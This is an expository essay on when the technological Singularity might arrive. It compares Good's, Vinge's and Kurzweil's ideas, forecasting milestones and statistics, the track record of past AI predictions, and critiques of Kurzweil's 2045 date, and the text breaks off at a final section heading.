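# When will the Singularity arrive, and can a new scientific paradigm bring it closer?

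## What does a prediction of the Singularity predict?

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and further progress becomes too fast or too strange to predict. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, as 1/x has none at zero. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), traces the word's use for technology to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann that a colleague described in 1958. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 article, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil spread it with a popular book in 2005. They did not all mean the same event, and forecasters have since added several narrower milestones, each with its own dates. A date for "the Singularity" is therefore hard to judge without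 knowing which event the forecaster means and how sure they are of the date.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Most of these forecasts rest on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. What would happen next follows in a few steps, which Chalmers spells out:

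1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at designing machines than any person.
3. So it could design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, its successor would be more intelligent than it is.
4. The same reasoning applies to the successor, and to whatever the successor builds.

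Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

The fourth step depends on an unstated assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without it, every machine could build a better one and there might still be no explosion, because the improvements could shrink. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain. But in Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, even though every machine builds a better one. Chalmers's defence is that the thesis only has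 to hold for certain systems, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The argument so far doesn't specify how long a generation takes. Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with a companion argument about speed that does. Suppose that designers double the speed of computers every two years, and that at some point the designers are themselves AI systems running on those computers. The next doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed, though it may allow speeds far beyond the human level.

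The length of a cycle depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. In the software loop, the main delay is training a new model. The chip production loop is the slowest because it requires building factories.

One can accept that machines will match people and still reject the intelligence explosion, as the philosopher David Thorstad does in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. An explosion would require growth to stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Even steady exponential growth may be too slow, since a thousandfold increase at 2% a year takes almost 350 years. Fast growth also tends to level off. Thorstad's example is a 1960 model in which world population was on course to become infinite in 2026. By 2019, the United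 Nations was projecting a plateau at around 11 billion. The example shows that a steep curve is weak evidence that growth will continue, though it doesn't show that machine intelligence will level off too. A forecast of human-level AI therefore predicts the Singularity only when combined with something like the proportionality thesis.

### Vinge's event and Kurzweil's

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's runaway process but focused on how it affects prediction. Vinge argued that once intelligence greater than ours drives events, we reach a point where "our models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers had noticed this first, when their most careful extrapolations kept running into something unknowable. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity; without it, the world would only become very rich in technology. Vinge listed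 four routes to such intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that user and machine count as one superhuman thinker, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge wrote that it would be surprising if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

Kurzweil starts from the pace of technology as a whole. According to MIT Libraries (2011), the 2005 book forecasts that the twenty-first century will bring as much progress as about 20,000 years would at the rate when Kurzweil wrote, and puts the Singularity in 2045. In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps that date and expects human-level AI by 2029. He predicts that the Singularity will be a merger in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, multiplying their computing power by millions. He uses "singularity"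 as a metaphor for a change that people cannot grasp with their present intelligence, and does not expect any rate of change to become infinite.

These are different events, and Kurzweil's own schedule puts them well over a decade apart. In Vinge's sense of the word, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is around 2030, when he expects machines to overtake people, not 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a commentary on the 2005 book, makes the related objection that the date in the 2040s is tied to hardware a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, and that it is unclear why the developments Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would not already have transformed the world.

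The theories behind the dates also differ. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's limit on prediction and Good's intelligence explosion support each other in their modest forms but conflict in their strong ones. If technology follows smooth curves that can be extrapolated to 2099, it can't also be true that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, or that a feedback loop will make progress faster than those curves.

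### The milestones that forecasters name

Forecasters today mostly name something easier to recognise than a Singularity. What they call a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated milestone. Five milestones matter most, and they run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

| Milestone | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks |
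| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI that a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Automation of all occupations | Machines that can do every job better and more cheaply than people, manual work included |

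These milestones could arrive in a different order. A SAR might appear before AGI does, because it could be weak at law or medicine. Automation of all occupations is last because it also needs capable robots, but it could come before superintelligence if those robots turned out to be easy to build.

SAR is the milestone closest to Good's argument, because it is when AI can take over the work of improving AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because its owners would use it to build better systems. Someone who doubts the proportionality thesis can agree that a SAR is near and still expect superintelligence to come decades after it. Of the milestones in the table, TED-AI is the best stand-in for the Singularity, because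 once it exists, machines have surpassed human intelligence by any ordinary standard. AGI falls short of that, so a date for AGI is at most an early bound on the date of the Singularity.

Forecasters can agree about what will happen and still give different dates. An engineer and an economist might both expect a laboratory to build AGI in 2030, and both expect it to take another thirty years before machines can do every job in hospitals, on farms and on building sites. If a journalist asks them when AI will match human workers, the engineer might answer 2030, thinking of AGI, while the economist answers 2060, thinking of all occupations. The journalist could then report their answers as a deep split among experts.

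A lag of that size has a precedent in American factories, where the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, according to work cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). The review also gives reasons why AI may spread faster: software needs no new wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

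Some gaps between predicted dates don't reflect a real difference in milestones. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Since a job is a bundle of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every job, which makes a 69-year gap very hard to defend as a considered view about the world. Much of the gap probably comes from how the survey asked the question.

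### Reading a forecast

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. A full forecast is a probability distribution: it assigns a chance to each year, and some chance to "never". Suppose a forecaster thinks ten futures equally likely, and AGI arrives in them in these years:

2029, 2029, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2040, 2050, 2070, 2150.

The most likely year, or mode, is 2029. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is about 2034. The mean, the average of the ten years, is about 2050. Someone with a single set of beliefs could therefore answer "when do you expect AGI?" with any of three dates, spread over two decades.

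The mean, the median and the most likely year differ because of the long tail of late dates. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it can be delayed almost without limit, so late surprises are larger than early ones. If the last future is changed from 2150 to 2350, the mean rises to about 2070, while the median and the most likely year stay the same. If it is changed to "never", the forecast has no mean, but the median is still 2034. That makes the median the most convenient single number, but it leaves out things that somebody making plans would want to know, such as this forecaster's 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and 30% chance of AGI after 2040.

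Real forecasts have had this shape. In a 2016 survey that Thorstad cites, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100. That puts 50 percentage points in the first 40 years and 40 points in the following 60.

Older predictions have to be put in a common form before anyone can compare them. Good wrote, in a passage that Vinge quotes, that an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century was "more probable than not", so his median date was no later than 2000. Chalmers lists this as a prediction of such a machine by 2000 and omits the odds. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100, which puts his median between about 2040 and 2100. Vinge gave a range of dates without probabilities.

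Forecasts also come with conditions. Chalmers's premises hold only "absent defeaters" such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, but they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development down by much, so a delay caused by such a slowdown would not make their forecast wrong.

### Required breakthroughs and shortcuts

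Two forecasters who agree on the milestone and the statistics can still differ because one thinks AI research is missing an idea. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the methods, assumptions and model solutions that a field shares. In Kuhn's account, most scientists spend their careers solving puzzles within a paradigm without questioning it. Results that do not fit accumulate until the field enters a crisis and a new paradigm replaces the old one, as Copernicus's astronomy replaced Ptolemy's.

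A breakthrough is a single new idea or result that makes something possible for the first time. It can be much smaller than a paradigm change and may leave the paradigm intact. AI researchers changed paradigms when they turned from writing rules by hand to training networks on data. The transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models are built on, was a breakthrough within the new paradigm.

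People make two different claims about a future paradigm. The first is that machines will never surpass human intelligence without it. Good held a view of this kind, since he thought nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without first learning more about how the brain works, or how people think. So did Chalmers in 2010, who thought the bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The second claim is that existing methods would eventually succeed, but a new paradigm would be a shortcut. Vinge made this kind of claim about amplifying human intelligence with computers. He expected AI research to succeed, but thought amplification was very likely easier.

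Compared with a forecast that leaves out new ideas, a required breakthrough can only delay the Singularity, while a shortcut can only bring it forward. Suppose that everything else TED-AI needs will be in place by 2040, and that a new idea takes two years to put to use. If somebody finds the idea in 2060 and it is required, TED-AI arrives in 2062. If it is only a shortcut, TED-AI arrives in 2040, before the idea is found. If somebody finds the idea in 2030, a shortcut brings TED-AI forward to 2032. If the idea is required, TED-AI still arrives in 2040, because the rest isn't ready sooner.

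A new idea may also be required for one milestone but not another. Perhaps a SAR can be built without new ideas, and could then look for any that superintelligence requires.

Whether a new paradigm can bring the Singularity closer depends first on whether the Singularity requires one. If it does, the Singularity can't happen until that paradigm is discovered, which nobody can schedule, and the paradigm brings it closer only by making it possible. If it doesn't, the effect of a new paradigm depends on how likely a person or an AI system is to find a shortcut before existing methods reach the Singularity, and on how many years the shortcut would save.

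## How accurate have past predictions been?

Forecasters have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and several of those dates have passed. The table lists the best-known predictions. It also includes the 1960 population model that Thorstad cites, because it rests on the same mathematics as an intelligence explosion. The entries for Simon, Minsky and Moravec follow The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online list.

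| Who and when | What they predicted | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, 1960 | World population becomes infinite | 13 November 2026 | Wrong |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Too soon |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, at better than even odds | 2000 | Too soon |
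| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so about 1997 | Too soon |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Too soon |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

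Every prediction about machines whose date has passed was too early, Simon's by at least 41 years and Moravec's by at least 16. These predictions came from insiders, including Simon and Minsky, who helped found AI research, and Moravec, a leading roboticist. Good's miss counts for less, since a forecast made with, say, 55% confidence should fail almost half the time.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions wrongly counts Vinge's prediction as a failure too. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge predicted the technology for superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023. But he also gave the window in the table, which has four years left. He wanted to name years that people could check because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years.

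Forecasters can also correctly predict an event but misjudge when it will happen. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997. Moravec, by contrast, was roughly right about how quickly computers would become more powerful, but humanlike abilities did not follow as he expected.

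But famous predictions are a skewed sample, because people with a startling date are more likely to publish it and later writers are more likely to quote it. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares six public statements from before 1980 with a survey of 63 researchers that the AI pioneer Donald Michie ran in the 1970s. The researchers Michie surveyed were apparently less optimistic than the six who made predictions unprompted. So it would be unfair to conclude from Simon's and Minsky's predictions that the whole field expected human-level AI within a generation.

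### The population formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois and published their formula in the journal *Science*. As Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, covering the years from AD 0 to 1958. Their idea was that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate. A larger population would therefore cope better with nature, and would grow faster per head as well as in total. The fitted formula was

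N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity.

An exponential curve never does this. In exponential growth, each person adds the same amount per year however many people there are, so

dN/dt = aN.

The population then doubles at fixed intervals. It can become as large as you like, but it is finite in every year. In von Foerster's model the growth rate per person rises in proportion to the population (to a close approximation), which adds another factor of N:

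dN/dt = aN².

If dN/dt = aN², then by the chain rule 1/N changes at a rate of −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −a. So 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite.

Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. In 1960, about 67 years remained, so the first doubling would take about 33 years, the next 17, and the next 8. Infinitely many doublings would fit into the 67 years. Solomonoff's argument about computer speed uses the same kind of series.

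The exact day means little, since the predicted date has a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe that people would multiply to infinity. He used the equation to draw attention to the problem of population growth.

The formula failed because it predicted that the population growth rate would keep rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as a broken feedback loop, in which more people had produced more technology, which had supported more people, until population growth slowed. The post *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the failure to the model's lack of resource limits. Alexander's explanation fits the facts better, since birth rates fell furthest in rich countries,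 where resources were least scarce.

Anyone who judged the formula by its fit would have trusted it for some thirty years after its mechanism had stopped working. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-up papers in *Science* includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987, and Willms notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. Fast growth in the 1960s had put population so far ahead that it took decades of slowing growth before it fell below the curve around 2000. The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when the actual population was just under 8 billion.

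Alexander suggests that AI could repair the loop, because it may let people turn money into researchers without waiting for anyone to be born. But the loop could fail in the same way again, since it runs only while every link holds, and a broken link may not show in the curve for a long time.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

A few famous misses can't show whether forecasters err systematically. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in a database of 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

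The forecasters had expressed themselves in many ways, so Armstrong read extracts and reduced each prediction to a single year:

- For a range of years, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% chance attached, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's answer.
- Where somebody had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

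These rules convert Vinge's window to 2017, 24 years after his paper. That date falls within the cluster that made Armstrong and Sotala's study well known. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that this distance suits forecasters because it is close enough to make their work matter but too far off to prove them wrong within their careers.

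Researchers do not tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them, as some people had suspected. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check put its arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The widely discussed finding that experts were no different from non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each person had made their prediction. That column marked 62 entries as "expert authority", which seems to have meant that an expert gave a date without reasons, or that a non-expert relied on experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups, so the study had partly compared people with themselves. Sotala (2016) acknowledged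 the mistake in a post of the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, using groups that AI Impacts had drawn up, and Grace published the result:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
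| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although some of them are tiny. Researchers who work on general intelligence expect it soonest. They may know more than other people, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought success was near.

AI Impacts did a more thorough clean-up for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results, repeated forecasts by one person within ten years and entries that were not about general AI, then added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. It also replaced Armstrong's single year with two dates, the latest at which the person implied that AI was still unlikely and the earliest by which they implied that it was likely. It did this because someone who expects AI "within about 100 years" has not predicted it for year 50. The medians were 2033 and 2037,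 a few years later than the 2030 that Armstrong's method gives.

In this version of the dataset, the six oldest forecasts all expected AI in less than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Among the remaining forecasts, those made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, so the expected date moved later as time passed. People who volunteered public predictions tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people gave in surveys, although about half of the surveys AI Impacts checked showed no such gap.

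It can be rational to keep pushing back a predicted date, even though doing so looks like admitting ignorance. Someone who thinks a missing idea is equally likely to be found in any year will keep moving the date back until somebody finds it.

The spreadsheet error doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's general point about expertise either. People become good at judging things when they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts that AI will arrive in 2040 gets no such feedback, so they have little chance to improve.

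### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of AI test scores a year or two ahead can be checked soon, and they have mostly underestimated progress. In 2021 a group led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. Progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was "much faster than predicted", Steinhardt wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the actual result was 50.3%.

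The score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training in mathematics, which Google published on the day the forecasts closed. Had Google waited until 1 July, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But timing doesn't fully explain the surprise, because a second team, which Steinhardt had paid to forecast the score for 2026, had put the chance of more than 50% by then at only about one in four. The contest forecasts were also well below the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, where forecasters expected 57.1% and models reached 67.5%. The forecasters were too optimistic on only one of the four tests, which measured how well image recognition withstands deliberate interference.

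The next year's forecasts were better. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that MATH scores had reached 69.6%, a little below the middle of Steinhardt's forecast and within the contest forecasters' range. The contest forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. The forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt, followed by AI experts in a separate tournament and then superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). That ranking is based on two benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were equally accurate over 38 questions on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate.

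The most recent scoring is the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the standing panel that made some of these forecasts. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
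| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
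| AI solves an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months. Todd's own formal forecasts were more accurate than most. In three cases the outcome fell within the stated range, and the other two forecasts predicted far slower progress than occurred.

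The most striking result is in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in September 2026. That is 28 years before the researchers' median date. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is compatible with a solution in 2026. The 7% chance that Todd gave for a solution before the end of 2027 is much harder to reconcile with it.

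Todd traces the errors to two causes. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible hedge at the time, because the forecasts would have been too high if progress had slowed again. Second, if scores on a hard test grow exponentially, a small mistake about the speed of growth becomes a large mistake about the score. A model that starts at 5% reaches 20% after a year if its score doubles every six months, but 40% if it doubles every four months.

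This comparison has several limitations. Todd chose the questions and graded the answers, including Todd's own, and some of the early forecasts were informal. Company leaders tend to make predictions in interviews, in looser language than a forecasting panel allows, so nobody can score their predictions on the same terms. The six rows in the table are also not independent tests, since faster progress in the underlying models would push all of them in the same direction. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, so they did not underestimate everything.

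The results depend on which predictions are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions, five of which it had settled by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failures included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, and Elon Musk's claim that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are too few to measure accuracy, and the site selects attention-getting ones. But the four failures concern jobs and general ability, while the largest errors in Todd's comparison concern mathematics and programming.

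### Correcting for past errors

Simon, Minsky and Moravec expected machines with general human abilities too early, while Steinhardt's and Todd's forecasters expected narrower achievements, such as scores on particular tests, too late. This difference matters when adjusting today's forecasts because both errors could recur together, with AI passing each test sooner than expected and still falling short of people in general. This happened with chess, where Deep Blue's victory brought nobody close to a machine that could do any work a man can do.

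Past errors suggest very different corrections to a current forecast, depending on which error is used. Suppose a forecaster says today that AGI will arrive at the end of 2032, six years from now. Simon and Newell's ten-year prediction for chess took 39 years to come true, and if the forecaster is wrong by the same factor, AGI will arrive around 2050. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it came within three points of that in September 2026, after about one year instead of about five. If the forecaster is wrong by that factor, AGI will arrive early in 2028.

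Both precedents are real, but we can't use the track record to choose between them, because the choice depends on whether AGI is more like the next benchmark or more like the general ability that Simon expected by 1985. Past errors do justify a wider range of dates than most forecasters give, extending both earlier and later. They also justify some suspicion of dates that people volunteer in public, and more trust in forecasters who have made short-range predictions and let others score them. Still, accuracy about next year's test scores is only weak evidence of accuracy about the Singularity, since no forecaster has ever had feedback on that.

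## Why did some expect it by 2045 and others not for 50 to 100 years or more?

Kurzweil and the best-known critics of his 2045 date disagreed mainly about software. Kurzweil thought it would keep pace with steadily improving hardware. The critics thought its progress depended on discoveries about how minds work, and that nobody could predict from a trend when those discoveries would come.

### The law of accelerating returns

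In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes how a single technology's performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as the method nears its limits, forming an S-curve on a graph. Kurzweil calls each such method a paradigm, using the word more narrowly than Kuhn did. One example is shrinking the transistors on a chip.

When one paradigm's curve begins to flatten, another takes over. In the 1950s engineers improved computers by shrinking vacuum tubes. As they approached the limit of that method, they had more and more reason to look for another, and transistors replaced the tubes. Each curve flattens, but the line along the top of all the curves keeps rising exponentially. If each paradigm improves performance a thousandfold over 20 years and then stops, three in a row improve it a billionfold in 60 years.

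Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to follow. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought on 49 machines. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

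The forecast therefore already includes new paradigms. Taking a few years off 2045 because somebody may invent a better kind of chip would count such inventions twice. A new paradigm would bring the date forward only if it came more quickly or improved performance more than earlier ones did. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* similarly argues that if making today's language models larger stops working, the leading companies will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and progress will resume where it left off. On this view, the existing trend is the best forecast even if the methods change. The argument depends on a suitable idea being within reach when the old method fails. That was true of chips, but nobody can be sure it is true of intelligence.

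Kurzweil explains the exponential growth by feedback, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dV/dt = abV.

This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. To explain why the doubling time has shortened, Kurzweil adds the amount that people spend on computers, N, which also grows exponentially:

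dW/dt = bNV, so dV/dt = abNV.

The growth rate is now abN, which rises with spending. Spending is finite in every year, so computing power never becomes infinite, unlike the population in von Foerster's formula.

The evidence for the law is weaker outside computing. Kurzweil held that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade. But overall progress has no countable unit like calculations per second, so any graph of it depends on which inventions its maker chooses to include.

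### How 2029 and 2045 come out

To put a date on human-level hardware, Kurzweil needed an estimate of what a brain does. He took 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, each connection performing 200 calculations per second. Multiplied together, these give 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He then fitted a formula to the machines of the twentieth century:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

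| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2 years and 3 months |
| 2000 | 3 × 10⁹ | 1 year and 2 months |
| 2024 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

The formula reaches the level of one brain at the end of 2023. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil lowered the brain estimate to 10¹⁶, moved the hardware date to about 2020, and allowed about another decade for the software. This led him to predict human-level AI by 2029.

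A strength of Kurzweil's method is that critics who attacked his brain estimate could move the date only slightly. If a brain does a thousand times more computation than he thought, the formula reaches that level in 2032, less than nine years later. The ten years allowed for software could be wrong by much more, because if software needs an idea that nobody has had, cheaper computers don't limit the delay.

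The date of 2045 comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructs from the book:

1. All human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each.
2. By 2030 the world spends $1 trillion a year on computers, or a billion times $1,000.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second. Each year's new computers therefore add 10²⁶, as much as all human brains.
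4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. Each year's new computers add 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil places the Singularity at the fourth step. To get there from the third, computing power per dollar has to grow a billionfold, or 30 doublings. Over 13 years, that means doubling about every five months. Kurzweil also gives a figure for the early 2030s that is a thousand times higher, and starting from that figure, doubling every eight months is enough.

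The factor of a billion is a choice, and with a factor of a million the same calculation gives a date four to seven years earlier. According to Penguin, which publishes the 2024 sequel, Kurzweil expects AI to become superintelligent during the 2030s.

Hardware has stayed fairly close to the predicted curve. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil estimates that a dollar buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as in 1939, which is a doubling about every 18 months. The 2001 formula implies a gain several times larger by the mid-2020s, but at the pace it predicts, that shortfall is a delay of only a few years.

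The case for the software was much weaker. Kurzweil argued that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, that databases of scans were doubling about as fast, and that working models of the brain followed soon after the data. As AI Impacts points out, he never converted these trends into a number of years or compared them with the progress of hardware. Doubling the data does not necessarily double our understanding. If each yearly doubling adds the same amount of understanding, then understanding grows at a constant rate and never accelerates.

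### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this part of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (MIT Technology Review, October 2011). They accepted that a Singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near.

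Allen and Greaves argued that running today's software faster won't produce a Singularity. Somebody has to write more intelligent software, and they argued that this requires a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. For Kurzweil's date to hold, research on the brain would have to speed up enormously. Allen and Greaves expected it to slow down because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. The main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find between its neural structures.

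AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides the argument into three possible routes to the software. Scientists could work out how the brain produces thought, copy a brain without a full theory of it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. Copying a brain, for instance, takes more than a good scan, because a scan doesn't show how each part behaves. AI Impacts judges that their article offers too little evidence of how fast any of this research was moving. Saying that progress is slow and there is far to go doesn't show that researchers will miss a particular date.

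Not every science gets more complicated as it advances, either. A reader of Kling's *The Complexity Brake* objected that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity that nobody knew was there. Both have a point, since Newton's laws left physicists with far more questions than before but also let engineers calculate the path of a cannonball without answering them. Engineers need only enough understanding to build something, which may be much less than scientists would want.

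### Breakthroughs that "don't arrive when predicted"

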